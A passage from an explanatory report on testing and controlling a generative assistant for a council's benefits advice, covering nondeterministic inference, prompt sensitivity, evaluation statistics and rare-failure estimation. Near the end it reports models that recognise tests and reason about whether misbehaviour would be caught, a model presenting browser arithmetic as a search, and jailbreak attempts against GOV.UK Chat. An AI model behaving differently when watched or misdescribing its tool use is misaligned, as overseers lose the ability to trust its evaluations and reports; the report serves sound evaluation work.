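Others soon adopted the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a repeatable mode for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, in the same month. vLLM, a competing program, also has one. Later measurements showed larger slowdowns. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests at once and got 931 tokens per second in the ordinary mode. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, all of them had to use the slower programs, and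 the total fell to about 415. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74%.

Both teams propose faster methods. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt separately and then fill every batch with dummy requests so that it always has the same size. In one test, a generation step took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with the fixed order of additions and 32.6 with their method. Gond and colleagues generate tokens at full speed and recheck them in groups of a fixed size. If a token fails the check, the software discards it and everything after it, and continues from the last good token. More than half of the requests needed no correction. Operators can limit this method to the requests that need it, such as those in an audit.

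A different approach is to make the rounding errors smaller, which should flip fewer ties. Yuan et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, do this by storing the model in 16-bit numbers to save memory but calculating in 32-bit numbers.

The existing repeatable modes do not always work. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested them in September 2026, changing the batch size and three other things that a server may vary, including whether it reuses stored calculations from an earlier request. It counted a match only if every score for the next token was identical to the last bit. The table combines the results of all four kinds of comparison, a total of 784 comparisons per model. Where it gives two numbers, they are for two versions of the same program.

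| Mode | Exact matches, Llama 3.1 8B | Exact matches, Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, ordinary | 282 | 78 |
| vLLM, repeatable | 784 and 784 | 209 and 447 |
| SGLang, ordinary | 269 | 130 |
| SGLang, repeatable | 784 and 402 | 291 and 338 |
| Vosti | 784 | 784 |

So an operator that tested vLLM's repeatable mode on Llama could have thought it had solved the problem, then lost the guarantee by switching to Gemma. Users would notice less variation than the numbers imply, because a tiny difference in a score seldom changes the chosen token. Qin and colleagues also built Vosti, the system that did best. They note that a mismatch is not necessarily a bug.

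The council can't control most of this if it rents its model from a supplier. To get repeatable answers, it would have to run a model itself or find a supplier that offers a repeatable mode, and accept slower responses in either case.

### The wording of the question

Claimants rarely word the same question the same way. One writes "do I need to declare a lodger?" and another writes "my nephew's moved in, is that ok". Even if both are in the same position and should get the same advice, the model receives different input.

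*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested prompts that differed in format but not in meaning. On LLaMA-2-13B, accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions were still sensitive to format. The 76-point figure should not be used to estimate how a current assistant will respond to the public, because the models tested are long out of date and the study varied how a developer lays out a prompt with worked examples, not how a claimant phrases a question.

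Sclar and colleagues also found that a format that worked well with one model was only weakly likely to work well with another. Anthropic described a similar problem in 2026, when it advised developers moving to Claude Opus 5 to delete instructions that tell the model to check its own work. Developers had written these instructions for earlier models, but Opus 5 checks its work without them and checks too much with them. Anthropic gives no figures, but its advice suggests that the council could not assume a well-tested system prompt would work equally well with a new model.

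Rewording a question can also make a scripted assistant pick a different stored answer, but an official has at least read that one.

### Earlier messages and retrieved documents

The model's input normally includes the conversation so far, because some questions can't be understood without it. If a user asks "Do I have to report it?", the right answer for a new lodger may be wrong for a pay rise.

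The earlier messages include the assistant's own answers, so a small chance difference in one reply can affect later ones. If a near-tie led the assistant to write "three months" in its first reply, the model will probably repeat "three months" when the claimant asks again. A second claimant who was first told "one month" could ask the same follow-up question in the same words and get a different deadline.

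A long conversation also gives the server's results more chances to vary. The server usually stores its calculations for earlier messages, but it may delete them when memory runs short and redo them later. Qin and colleagues tested Llama in vLLM's ordinary mode with and without stored calculations. The scores matched exactly in only three of 14 comparisons.

Changing models in the middle of a conversation can remove part of the input. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and later replies can draw on those steps. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, most other models cannot read the steps that Opus 5.5 has written. If an operator such as the council switches to one of them, perhaps to save money on easy questions, Anthropic's software leaves the steps out and the request succeeds without an error message.

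Retrieval adds another source of variation. Suppose the council's software gives the model the five passages most similar to the question. The search may return different passages for a claimant who writes "lodger" than for one who writes "nephew", so the wording affects the answer through both the search and the model. The passages can also change when nobody has edited the relevant rule. If the council publishes a new page about student tenants, a passage from it may rank fifth for a question about lodgers and displace the one that states the deadline. The model then has to answer without that passage. An official who checked only whether the lodger page was still correct would find nothing wrong, so the council should record which passages the model received for each answer.

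### When the supplier changes the model

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models on the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84% in March to 51% in June, while GPT-3.5 became much more accurate.

This result does not establish that GPT-4 had become worse at mathematics. Each question has only two possible answers, so if about half the numbers were prime, a model that always gave the same answer would score around 50%. A change in how the model tends to answer could therefore look like a loss of ability. Chen and colleagues attributed part of the fall to GPT-4 no longer following an instruction to reason step by step. The study is better evidence for its more modest claim that a service can change substantially within a few months while its name stays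 the same, which would be enough to cause trouble for the council.

Suppliers now publish more about such changes. Anthropic lists several ways in which Opus 5.5 differs from Opus 5 even if an operator changes only the model's name in its software. For example, the default effort level is medium instead of high, and there is an additional safety filter for biology. OpenAI's notes on its GPT-6.2 models describe a change in how its software handles a field for top-level instructions, where an operator might put its system prompt. OpenAI treats changes in how a model responds to prompts as compatible with existing software, according to a copy of its *Backward compatibility* page. An update that changes the advice on the council's website would therefore count as compatible if the website kept working.

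The same page recommends fixing, or "pinning", the model version. Many suppliers offer dated versions, but only for a limited time. OpenAI has announced that it will shut down gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 on 1 April 2027, less than 17 months after the date in its name. Developers may have only about three months' notice of a shutdown. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company told developers on 8 May 2026 that it would shut down two of its chat models on 10 August.

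The software around a model can also change while the model version stays the same. Anthropic's *Release notes* for 3 November 2026 state that text from three existing models now carries a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies it as AI-generated. The mark may be missing from one of the three models' text if the operator has changed the temperature. This suggests that the watermark affects which tokens the software picks, in which case the wording of answers could have changed under the same model name.

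### Different words or different advice?

Much of this variation is harmless. All 1,000 answers agreed on Feynman's birthplace, since Queens is part of New York City, though two answers chosen at random would match word for word at most 8% of the time. But other differences matter. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work on hosted models in which the best and worst scores on a task differed by up to 70% across repeated runs, even with settings that were supposed to make the results repeatable. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which argues against making models deterministic, still calls the effects of such variation "not purely cosmetic".

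An operator therefore needs to measure whether answers agree in meaning, and counting shared words does this poorly. "You must report this within one month" and "You must report this within three months" share five of their seven words but give different deadlines. "Tell us no later than a month after the change" shares hardly any words with the first sentence but gives the same advice.

A better method is to collect many answers to one question and sort them into groups with the same meaning. A person can do the sorting, or a second model can check whether each answer in a pair implies the other. Suppose the council asks about lodgers 20 times. Seventeen answers say one month, two say three months and one gives no deadline. The largest group contains 85% of the answers, which is the simplest measure of consistency. Semantic entropy also takes the other groups into account. If $p_k$ is the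 share of answers in group $k$, then

$$H=-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k = 0.52,\qquad e^{H}\approx 1.7$$

so the answers are as varied as if the assistant were choosing evenly between 1.7 different pieces of advice. A perfectly consistent assistant would score 1.

The result depends on who or what sorts the replies into groups. A model that overlooks the difference between "unless" and "if" would group opposite instructions together. For questions with a definite answer, such as a deadline, the council could avoid most of these errors by extracting only that answer from each reply and comparing those. None of these measures shows whether the advice is correct, because an assistant that said "three months" all 20 times would get a perfect score even if that was wrong.

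### What repeatable answers are good for

The main benefit of a fixed version and repeatable inference is that the operator can reproduce a failure. If a claimant complains about a wrong deadline, the council can rerun the conversation and get the same answer. It can then remove one of the retrieved passages or change a line of the system prompt, and if the answer changes, the edit caused it. Without repeatability, the answer might have changed by chance. To rerun the conversation, the council needs a full record of the input, including the system prompt, the earlier messages, the passages and any random seed (the number the software uses to generate its random draws). It also needs similar equipment, because Zhao and colleagues do not claim that their method gives the same answers on different hardware or with a different version of the software.

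Repeatability does not make answers better. Qin and colleagues point out that a system can meet their definition of determinism and still produce the wrong text. Repeatability can even spread an error to more people. Suppose that for a question about student tenants, the model gives the wrong deadline a probability of 0.52 and the right one 0.45. If the software draws at random at a temperature of 1, about half of the claimants who ask would get the wrong deadline. If it always takes the likeliest token, all of them would. For the lodger question, where the right token has a probability of 0.92, always taking the likeliest token would remove the error. Drawing several answers at random would have shown the council that the two student deadlines were almost equally likely, which it could not learn from a single repeatable answer.

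The guarantee also applies only when the entire input is identical. If the system prompt includes the date, the input changes every day, even when a claimant asks the same question in the same words. Repeatability doesn't help the council predict the answer to a new question, such as the one about the landlord who is the claimant's aunt.

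## What can testing before release show?

The council can read all 400 of its scripted assistant's answers in two working days, but it still has to test the assistant, because reading the answers does not show which one a claimant will get. Conversations add to the work, because if any answer can follow any other, there are 160,000 possible sequences of two answers and 64 million of three. Some faults, like Wysa's cheerful reply to the tester who was looking forward to throwing up, appear only at a particular point in a sequence.

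### Testing a scripted assistant

Some programs generate test conversations automatically. *Test Case Generation for Dialogflow Task-Based Chatbots* (Rapisarda, Clerissi and colleagues, 2025) compared three of them on seven small chatbots built with Google's Dialogflow platform. Botium builds tests from a chatbot's design files. Charm does the same but also rewords the user's messages, for example by translating them into another language and back. CTG, the team's own tool, holds conversations with the chatbot and records its replies as the expected replies in its tests.

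The team planted 97 faults, each in its own copy of a chatbot, to see how many the tests would catch. One copy might lack an intent, and another might treat an ordinary intent as the fallback.

| | Botium | Charm | CTG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests generated | 525 | 106 | 546 |
| Tests that were themselves correct | 61% | 82% | 95% |
| Intents covered | 74% | 51% | 74% |
| Possible details covered, such as types of appointment | 26% | 26% | 47% |
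| Planted faults caught | 47% | 45% | 57% |

Even the best tool missed 42 of the 97 faults, in chatbots with no more than 11 intents each. All three tools work from phrases the developers supplied, so they seldom send a message that the chatbot should fail to understand. They therefore often leave the fallback answer untested, although claimants see it whenever the script doesn't cover their message.

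Multi-step conversations also caused problems. Botium opened one test of a currency converter with "now into Euros", which means nothing until the user has named an amount. The converter correctly rejected the message, and the test failed. CTG avoids this mistake by building each conversation step by step, but it uses the chatbot's recorded replies as the expected answers. If a reply is wrong when recorded, the tests can detect later changes to it but not the original error.

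*Towards Multi-Platform Mutation Testing of Task-based Chatbots* (2025) reports early results showing similar weaknesses in test generators on Rasa, a rival platform. Clerissi and Micucci have registered a plan for a much larger comparison of five tools on 45 chatbots but have not yet published results.

Some of the incorrect tests failed only because the chatbot's wording varied. A hotel chatbot could greet users with "Hi" or "Good day", and a test that expected one failed when it got the other. Clerissi and Micucci describe how a test can avoid this by checking which intent the message activated and ignoring the wording of the reply. This check is enough for a scripted assistant because an official has already read every reply attached to the intent.

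### Who decides whether a generated answer is right?

Testers have no stored text to compare a generated answer with, and often no intent to check either. Suppose the council's test question is "my nephew moved in last week, do I need to tell you?" Thousands of differently worded answers would be acceptable, and thousands of unacceptable ones would look much like them. Software testers call the difficulty of deciding whether an output is correct the oracle problem.

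The most direct way to test an assistant's answers is to have experts assess them. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the team behind GOV.UK Chat, the British government's generative assistant, used experts together with automated tools, and that accuracy rose from 76% to 90%. Assessors counted an answer as accurate only if it met every standard for published guidance, so many of the "inaccurate" answers were incomplete rather than false. A different definition of accuracy would have given the same answers a different score.

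A rubric spells out what counts as a correct answer. The University of Notre Dame advises its departments to test a chatbot with 50 to 100 questions and to write down beforehand what a correct answer to each should contain. For the nephew question, the council's rubric might require the answer to state, in any wording, that the claimant must report the change within one month. It might also forbid any promise about the effect on the benefit.

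Notre Dame rates each answer as correct, thin, wrong or harmful, and a single harmful answer blocks the launch. The university also tells departments to set the pass mark before they see any results, because otherwise it "drifts to match whatever you got". This is good advice for an operator that has already announced a launch date and may be under pressure to accept a lower mark.

Experts are slow, so developers increasingly use a second model to grade answers. The grading model receives the conversation and a description of the fault to look for, and returns a verdict. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used GPT-5 Thinking to label the answers of later models in the same series. They state that they validated their graders but that the graders may be imperfect.

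The council could validate a judge by having officials grade the same answers, but the percentage of matching verdicts is a poor measure of success. Suppose officials fail 50 of 1,000 answers. A useless judge that passes everything agrees with them 95% of the time. A better judge catches 40 of the 50 and wrongly fails 30 good answers, which brings its agreement to only 96%. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

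$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both graders kept their pass rates but assigned verdicts at random. The useless judge scores 0 and the better one scores 0.65. The better judge still passed a fifth of the bad answers, which the council would want to know separately.

Model judges also have consistent biases. They tend to prefer longer answers and text that resembles their own, and when they compare two answers, the order can affect which one they choose. The council can check for length bias by padding some answers with harmless sentences, and for order bias by swapping the answers. A preference for text like the judge's own is harder to rule out if the judge and the assistant come from the same supplier.

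### Checking answers against each other

Metamorphic tests get around part of the oracle problem. The tester does not need to know the right answer to a question, only how the answers to related questions should compare. The council could use relations such as these:

- If a claimant writes "lodger" in one message and "someone renting my spare room" in another, the deadline should be the same.
- If two claimants differ only in their names, they should get the same advice.
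- If a claimant's savings rise and nothing else changes, the estimated benefit should not rise.

A program can generate thousands of such pairs and flag the ones that break a relation, so a person has to read only those. To check the relation, the program must first extract the deadline or the amount from each answer.

Like other measures of consistency, metamorphic tests cannot show that the advice is correct, so they do not replace experts. The relations can also be wrong: an official might assume that moving a claim from March to April should change nothing, forgetting that the rates change in April. Researchers have applied the method to chatbots since at least 2019, but Clerissi and Micucci had to drop a metamorphic tool from their planned comparison because it was unavailable.

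Testing one answer per wording is not enough. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. If one wording produces a harmful answer once in 100,000 times and another once in 100, a test that asks each once will almost certainly find no difference.

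### How much does a clean record prove?

The calculation for Woebot's 2,207 clean replies works for any number $n$ of independent answers. Its result is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate $p$:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, which gives the rule of three:

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The table applies the rule to the council's 10,000 questions a day and assumes that an official needs two minutes to grade an answer.

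| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in use at that rate | Grading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 a day | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 a day | 33 hours |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 a day | 333 hours |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 every ten days | 10,000 hours |

The test in the first row is about as large as the one Notre Dame recommends. A test of that size can show that a chatbot is bad, but a chatbot with a perfect score could still give hundreds of bad answers a day. In the last row, the assistant fails once in 100,000 answers. To rule out any higher rate, the council needs about 300,000 tests without a failure. That is a month's worth of questions, and one official would take about six years to grade the answers.

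A single failure during the test would raise the number of tests required to about 474,000. Even an assistant that fails only once in 500,000 answers, a fifth of the rate the council allows, has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 300,000 tests.

A model judge makes the workload manageable. If it wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, the officials have to check about 300 answers by hand, which takes ten hours. Missed failures are a bigger problem, because a judge that misses half of them doubles the bound, and the council would then need 600,000 tests to reach the same conclusion.

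The rule also depends on which questions the council asks. If it draws them at random from real traffic, the bound applies to that traffic, at least until people start asking about something new. Notre Dame recommends that at least 15–20% of a test set should be edge cases, including abusive messages and hints of a crisis. Such a set is better for finding faults, but the resulting failure rate applies only to that mixture of questions. Asking 1,000 questions 300 times each is not the same as running 300,000 independent tests, because it still covers only 1,000 questions.

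GOV.UK Chat's pilots provide a real example. Users made 508 attempts to "jailbreak" the assistant, which means tricking it into an inappropriate or harmful answer, and the Government Digital Service reports that its guardrails stopped all of them. The rule of three gives an upper bound of $3/508$, or about 0.6%. Up to one attempt in 170 could succeed without contradicting the record. (An attempt that succeeded without anyone noticing would be missing from the record altogether.)

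That bound holds only for more attempts of the same kind, but an attacker whose first message fails can change it and try again. Even with a fixed success rate of 0.5%, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who learns from each refusal may need fewer. Once someone finds a wording that works, they can reuse it or post it online, and the success rate among later attempts could quickly jump from below 0.6% to almost 100%. The 508 failed attempts would then no longer represent what people were sending.

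### Estimating failures that are too rare to observe

Few operators can run and grade 300,000 tests for every version of an assistant, so researchers have looked for ways to use smaller samples to estimate how often rare failures occur.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, took a first step with tiny models of one, two and four layers. They fed the models random strings of tokens and estimated how often a model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next. They had run about 4.3 billion inputs for each case, so they knew that the true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Their estimation methods could use only 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would almost never have produced the event.

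The best methods used importance sampling. The idea is to sample from a changed distribution in which the failure is common, then count each failure for less. If $p(x)$ is the original probability of a case $x$, $q(x)$ is its probability under the changed distribution and $h(x)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, then

$$P(\text{failure})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)\right]$$

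Suppose one wrong answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the council's model and 1 in 10 under an altered copy. The council counts each occurrence from the copy as a thousandth of a failure. In 500 answers, the copy produces it about 50 times, which gives the right estimate of $50\times0.001/500=1/10{,}000$. The original model would probably not produce it at all in 500 answers.

Wu and Hilton also tried splitting the model's internal state into two parts, treating them as independent and recombining parts from different runs, so that a few thousand runs yield millions of artificial cases. This method performed worse than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling. Because it doesn't need to find an actual failure, it could work where no search succeeds. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that for the rarest outputs, importance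 sampling over inputs often finds no input that triggers them and so returns an estimate of zero. An operator could easily mistake that zero for evidence that the model won't produce those outputs.

Random strings and single tokens are very different from a claimant's question and a wrong deadline. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) came closer to real use. It estimated how likely each test question was to produce a bad answer, rather than just whether it produced one, and then examined how this probability grew among the worst questions as the test set got larger.

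If the council has tested 1,000 questions, it can estimate how bad the worst 1 in 100 are and how bad the worst 1 in 1,000 are. Jones and colleagues found that the logarithm of these probabilities tends to follow a power law, so each tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies the logarithm by roughly the same factor. Suppose the worst 1 in 100 questions produce a bad answer at least once in 10,000 tries ($10^{-4}$), and the worst 1 in 1,000 at least once in 1,000 tries ($10^{-3}$). The exponent has shrunk to three quarters of its size. If the pattern continues, the forecasts are:

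- For the worst question in 10,000, $10^{-2.25}$, or about one bad answer in 178.
- For the worst question in 100,000, $10^{-1.69}$, or about one in 49.

The council would expect a question of the first kind about once a day and one of the second kind about every ten days. The actual method fits a line through the ten worst questions in the test set, which makes it less erratic than a line through two points but still sensitive to which questions happened to be in the set.

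Jones and colleagues tested the method by making forecasts from 100 to 1,000 questions and comparing them with what happened on 10,000 to 90,000. Most of the questions were attempts to get instructions for making dangerous substances from Claude models that are now old. The forecast for the single worst question was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

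The method assumes that the public will send the same kinds of questions as the testers did, only more of them. Jones and colleagues say that attackers may adapt and that users may find new purposes for a model, but they did not study either. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses answers that express the same content in other words. In a smaller test, they sampled full answers and searched for a keyword such as "bleach", which would also count a warning never to mix bleach with other cleaners.

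Measuring how likely a model is to fail on each question takes many answers per question. Angell and colleagues gave five small models 313 harmful requests, first taking each model's most likely answer and then sampling 10,000 answers to every request. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of its 10,000 sampled answers was harmful for 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the shares were 0.3% and 17.9%.

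A model judge produced these verdicts, and with so many answers, even a low error rate matters. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of the requests would have had at least one safe answer marked harmful. The judge probably did better than that, since it flagged answers from Olmo in fewer than a fifth of the requests.

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to avoid generating 10,000 answers each time. They adjusted each model's internal calculations to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from the altered model and corrected their estimates for the change. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The technique also worked for invented facts and flattery, which are more likely problems for a benefits assistant than bomb-making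 instructions.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model unchanged. The program pauses partway through the answers, uses the model's internal signals to guess which partial answers will lead to a failure, and draws more of its remaining samples from those. An operator that rents its model usually cannot see or alter those internals, so the council cannot use either technique.

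Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate how often rare failures occur using only a model's answers. Their method sends a batch of random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme answers, searches for similar prompts whose answers are at least as extreme, and repeats. If each round keeps a tenth of the prompts, four rounds reach a probability of $0.1^4$, or 1 in 10,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, the team estimated how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would produce excessively long answers.

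Length suits this method because the search can move gradually from a long answer to a very long one. An incorrect deadline of "three months" has no milder version for the search to follow. The prompts are also artificial strings of tokens, and the results changed considerably with how the team generated the prompts. Eshra and colleagues warn that their figures do not estimate how often a behaviour will occur in deployment. The figures are more useful for comparing models under the same conditions.

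### Testing again after a change

A regression test repeats earlier tests after a change to check whether anything has stopped working. For a scripted assistant, a program can send the old questions and compare the replies word for word. With generated answers, most of the wording will differ even if nothing is wrong, so the operator has to grade the new answers with its rubric or judge. The operator should also ask each question several times, since a single changed answer may be due to chance.

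Notre Dame tells departments to rerun their question set whenever the content changes, because fixes can break answers that used to be right. The council should do the same after a change of model or system prompt. Detecting a small side effect takes far more than 100 questions.

Past conversations are a much larger source of test questions. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, took about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying information and cut each one off after a message from the user. They had a new model write the next reply, and their graders counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about the use of tools. The resulting rates served as forecasts, which the team checked with the same graders after the new model's release. (A grader with a constant bias could still score well here, since the forecast is only of what the same grader will report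 later.)

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the forecast is 10 cases per 100,000, the actual rate might typically be 15 or 7. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, forecasts from replayed conversations got the direction right 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, which consists of prompts that have caused trouble before, covers only disallowed content such as sexual material. In those categories, its results gave the right direction 54% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 92% for the replayed conversations.

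The overall result for GPT-5.4 was weaker. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would be more accurate than assuming no change, but the data across all 20 categories did not support it. Many rates had hardly moved, so assuming no change was hard to improve on. The team also predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic and presents this as a search, but later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. It attributes most of its large errors to differences between the test environment and the real one, such as tools that behave differently in a replay, and expects better engineering to reduce them.

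The council could replay its own logs in this way. It has plenty of questions to use, but they were written to a scripted assistant, and people may write longer and more personal messages once they notice that the new one can understand them. A replay also tests only the next reply, because the claimant's following message depends on what the assistant said. Nor can it reveal very rare failures. OpenAI says its own experiments could detect failures only down to a rate of about one in 200,000 messages. At the council, a failure at that rate would occur about once every 20 days.

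The council should find out how much the failure rate varies under the same model before it blames a new model for an increase. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often changed more while one model was in use than between that model and its successor, although updates to the system prompt may explain part of this.

### Models that recognise a test

All these estimates assume that the model answers a test question as it would answer the same question from the public. Williams and colleagues warn that models sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently as a result. In examples from OpenAI, the intermediate steps of reasoning models include discussion of what a test is for, what an evaluator might like and whether anyone would catch the model misbehaving.

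OpenAI also asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from real use or from a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, 5.1% of replayed ones and almost 100% of those from traditional test sets. The test sets that OpenAI names consist mainly of artificial examples, and at least one is a programming benchmark, so a council's test questions about lodgers might be harder to tell from real ones.

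This experiment shows that the model can distinguish the two when asked. It does not measure how much the model's answers change, or whether it makes the distinction unprompted. To look for signs that it does, OpenAI searched the intermediate steps for unprompted remarks about tests or oversight. Such remarks were about as common in replayed conversations as in real ones, and much more common in the traditional tests. The search works only if models write these thoughts down, and OpenAI cautions that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions.

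If a model does behave better in tests, even 300,000 clean answers to neatly written questions would give the council no bound on the failure rate for real ones. Using claimants' own messages, as Notre Dame recommends for other reasons, removes the most obvious clue that the model is being tested. The council should keep the spelling mistakes and run the tests with the same system prompt and documents that the public version will use. It can also compare the failure rates for real and invented questions of similar difficulty. If the model fails much more often on the real ones, the invented ones are a poor guide, even if nobody can tell whether the model recognised them as tests.

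## How precisely can an operator change what the assistant says?

Suppose the council's tests show that its assistant gives student tenants the wrong deadline. If the assistant were scripted, an official would correct that one answer without changing the other 399.

A generated answer has no stored text to correct, so the council has to change something that produced it. Whatever the council changes will usually have produced other answers too.

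| What the council changes | Which other answers can change |
|---|---|
| A source document | Any answer that draws on a passage from it |
| The search settings | Any answer that uses retrieval |
| A guardrail | Any answer that the new check blocks or replaces |
| The system prompt | All of them |
| The model, through training or replacement | All of them |

Correcting a document has the narrowest effect, but it helps only if the document caused the error. If the page already gives the deadline as one month and the model misread it, the council has nothing to correct on the page.

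The team behind GOV.UK Chat has the same problem on a larger scale, with an assistant that covers hundreds of thousands of pages. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) states that "we cannot make ad-hoc fixes to the product targeted at specific queries". Instead, the team changes the system prompt, which pages the search prefers, how a model sorts incoming questions and what the guardrails block. With each round of changes, the team aims to improve at least one of six qualities, such as completeness, without making the others worse. Even when the changes achieve this on average, some individual answers can get worse.

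The council's assistant covers far fewer topics, so the council could add a line about student tenants to the system prompt, but this might also change the assistant's answers about lodgers and appeals.

### Reachable and controllable answers

Before spending weeks rewording a prompt, the council would like to know whether any wording could produce the answers it wants. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a problem in control theory, the mathematics engineers use for thermostats and autopilots.

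They describe a conversation as a process that someone steers. It starts from an opening text. At each turn a person supplies an input, such as a request or a correction, and the model produces a new text. A measuring function then gives that text a value, which might be its length or a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". Two definitions follow:

- The reachable set contains every value that some series of inputs can produce from one particular opening.
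- The controllable set contains the values that inputs can produce from every opening. Cheng and colleagues also define a looser version that allows failure from a small share of openings.

Suppose the council wants one-sentence replies and tries four openings. If some instruction produces a one-sentence reply from three of them, one-sentence length is reachable from those three. One-sentence length belongs to the controllable set only if the council accepts failure from a quarter of openings.

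Nobody can try every input, so the method draws inputs at random and records which values appear. Theorem 1 gives the number of samples, $m$, that are enough for one opening:

$$m\ge\max\left(N,\ \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of classes into which the measuring function sorts the answers, $p$ is the smallest probability that matters to the operator, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of missing a class with probability at least $p$. The second term extends the calculation behind the rule of three to $N$ classes. The chance of missing at least one such class is at most $N(1-p)^m$, and setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives the formula.

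For two classes, safe and unsafe, and a 5% risk, the council needs

$$\frac{\log(0.05/2)}{\log(1-0.01)}\approx 367.04$$

or 368 samples if it wants to find anything with a probability of at least 1%. If it lowers $p$ to 0.001%, it needs about 369,000.

The theorem guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the sample includes every class that comes up with probability at least $p$. If 368 conversations contain no unsafe answer, the council can conclude with that confidence that unsafe answers make up less than 1% of the answers its inputs produce from that opening. Unsafe answers could still occur, because the guarantee doesn't cover classes rarer than $p$. The rule of three requires only about 300 samples, but it protects against missing one class instead of two. The theorem assumes nothing about how the model works, so an operator can apply it to a rented model.

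A claim about openings in general takes far more testing. If the council accepts failure from a tenth of openings and sets the two other error limits in Theorem 2 at 5%, it needs 57 openings. It also needs more than 368 samples for each, because a 5% risk of error on each of 57 openings could leave only about a 5% chance that every estimate is right. Cutting the risk to 0.1% per opening requires 757 samples for each, or about 43,000 conversations in total, for an overall confidence of about 90%.

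### The formality experiment

Cheng and colleagues tried the method on a seemingly easy task. They asked three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters to write a story with a given formality between 0 and 1, and a separate program scored each story. If the score was off, they told the model in the next message whether its story was too formal or too informal and gave it the requested and actual scores. Each conversation had five turns.

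Without examples in the request, none of the three models (Qwen3-4B, Gemma3-4B and SmolLM3-3B) was fully controllable within five turns, and all of them leaned towards formal text. With five examples, all but SmolLM3-3B became fully controllable. The models also tended to overshoot the target after a correction.

A model can be fully controllable without doing what the operator asks, because the definition requires only that some request leads to each level of formality. A model that wrote casual stories when asked for formal ones, and vice versa, could meet it. Cheng and colleagues therefore also measured how far the formality of the result was from the level requested. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, given no examples, missed by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for picking a formality at random. Qwen3-4B did much better with five examples and five turns, with a median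 error of 0.09.

Part of the error may come from the scale, because nobody had told the models what a formality of 0.3 sounds like. This could explain why examples helped so much. On other tasks, such as producing an even number or a text of a given length, Gemma3-4B matched the requests almost perfectly.

The experiment used small models, and Cheng and colleagues state that the guarantees hold only for the inputs, openings and measuring function they used. The council would have to repeat the whole experiment with its own questions, and again if claimants started asking different ones.

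### When the user asks for something the system prompt forbids

Operators mostly control larger models through the system prompt. Suppose the council's prompt contains the rule "Do not estimate how much benefit a claimant will receive", and a claimant writes, "just a rough figure, I won't hold you to it". Developers train their models to follow the operator's instruction over the user's request, with varying success.

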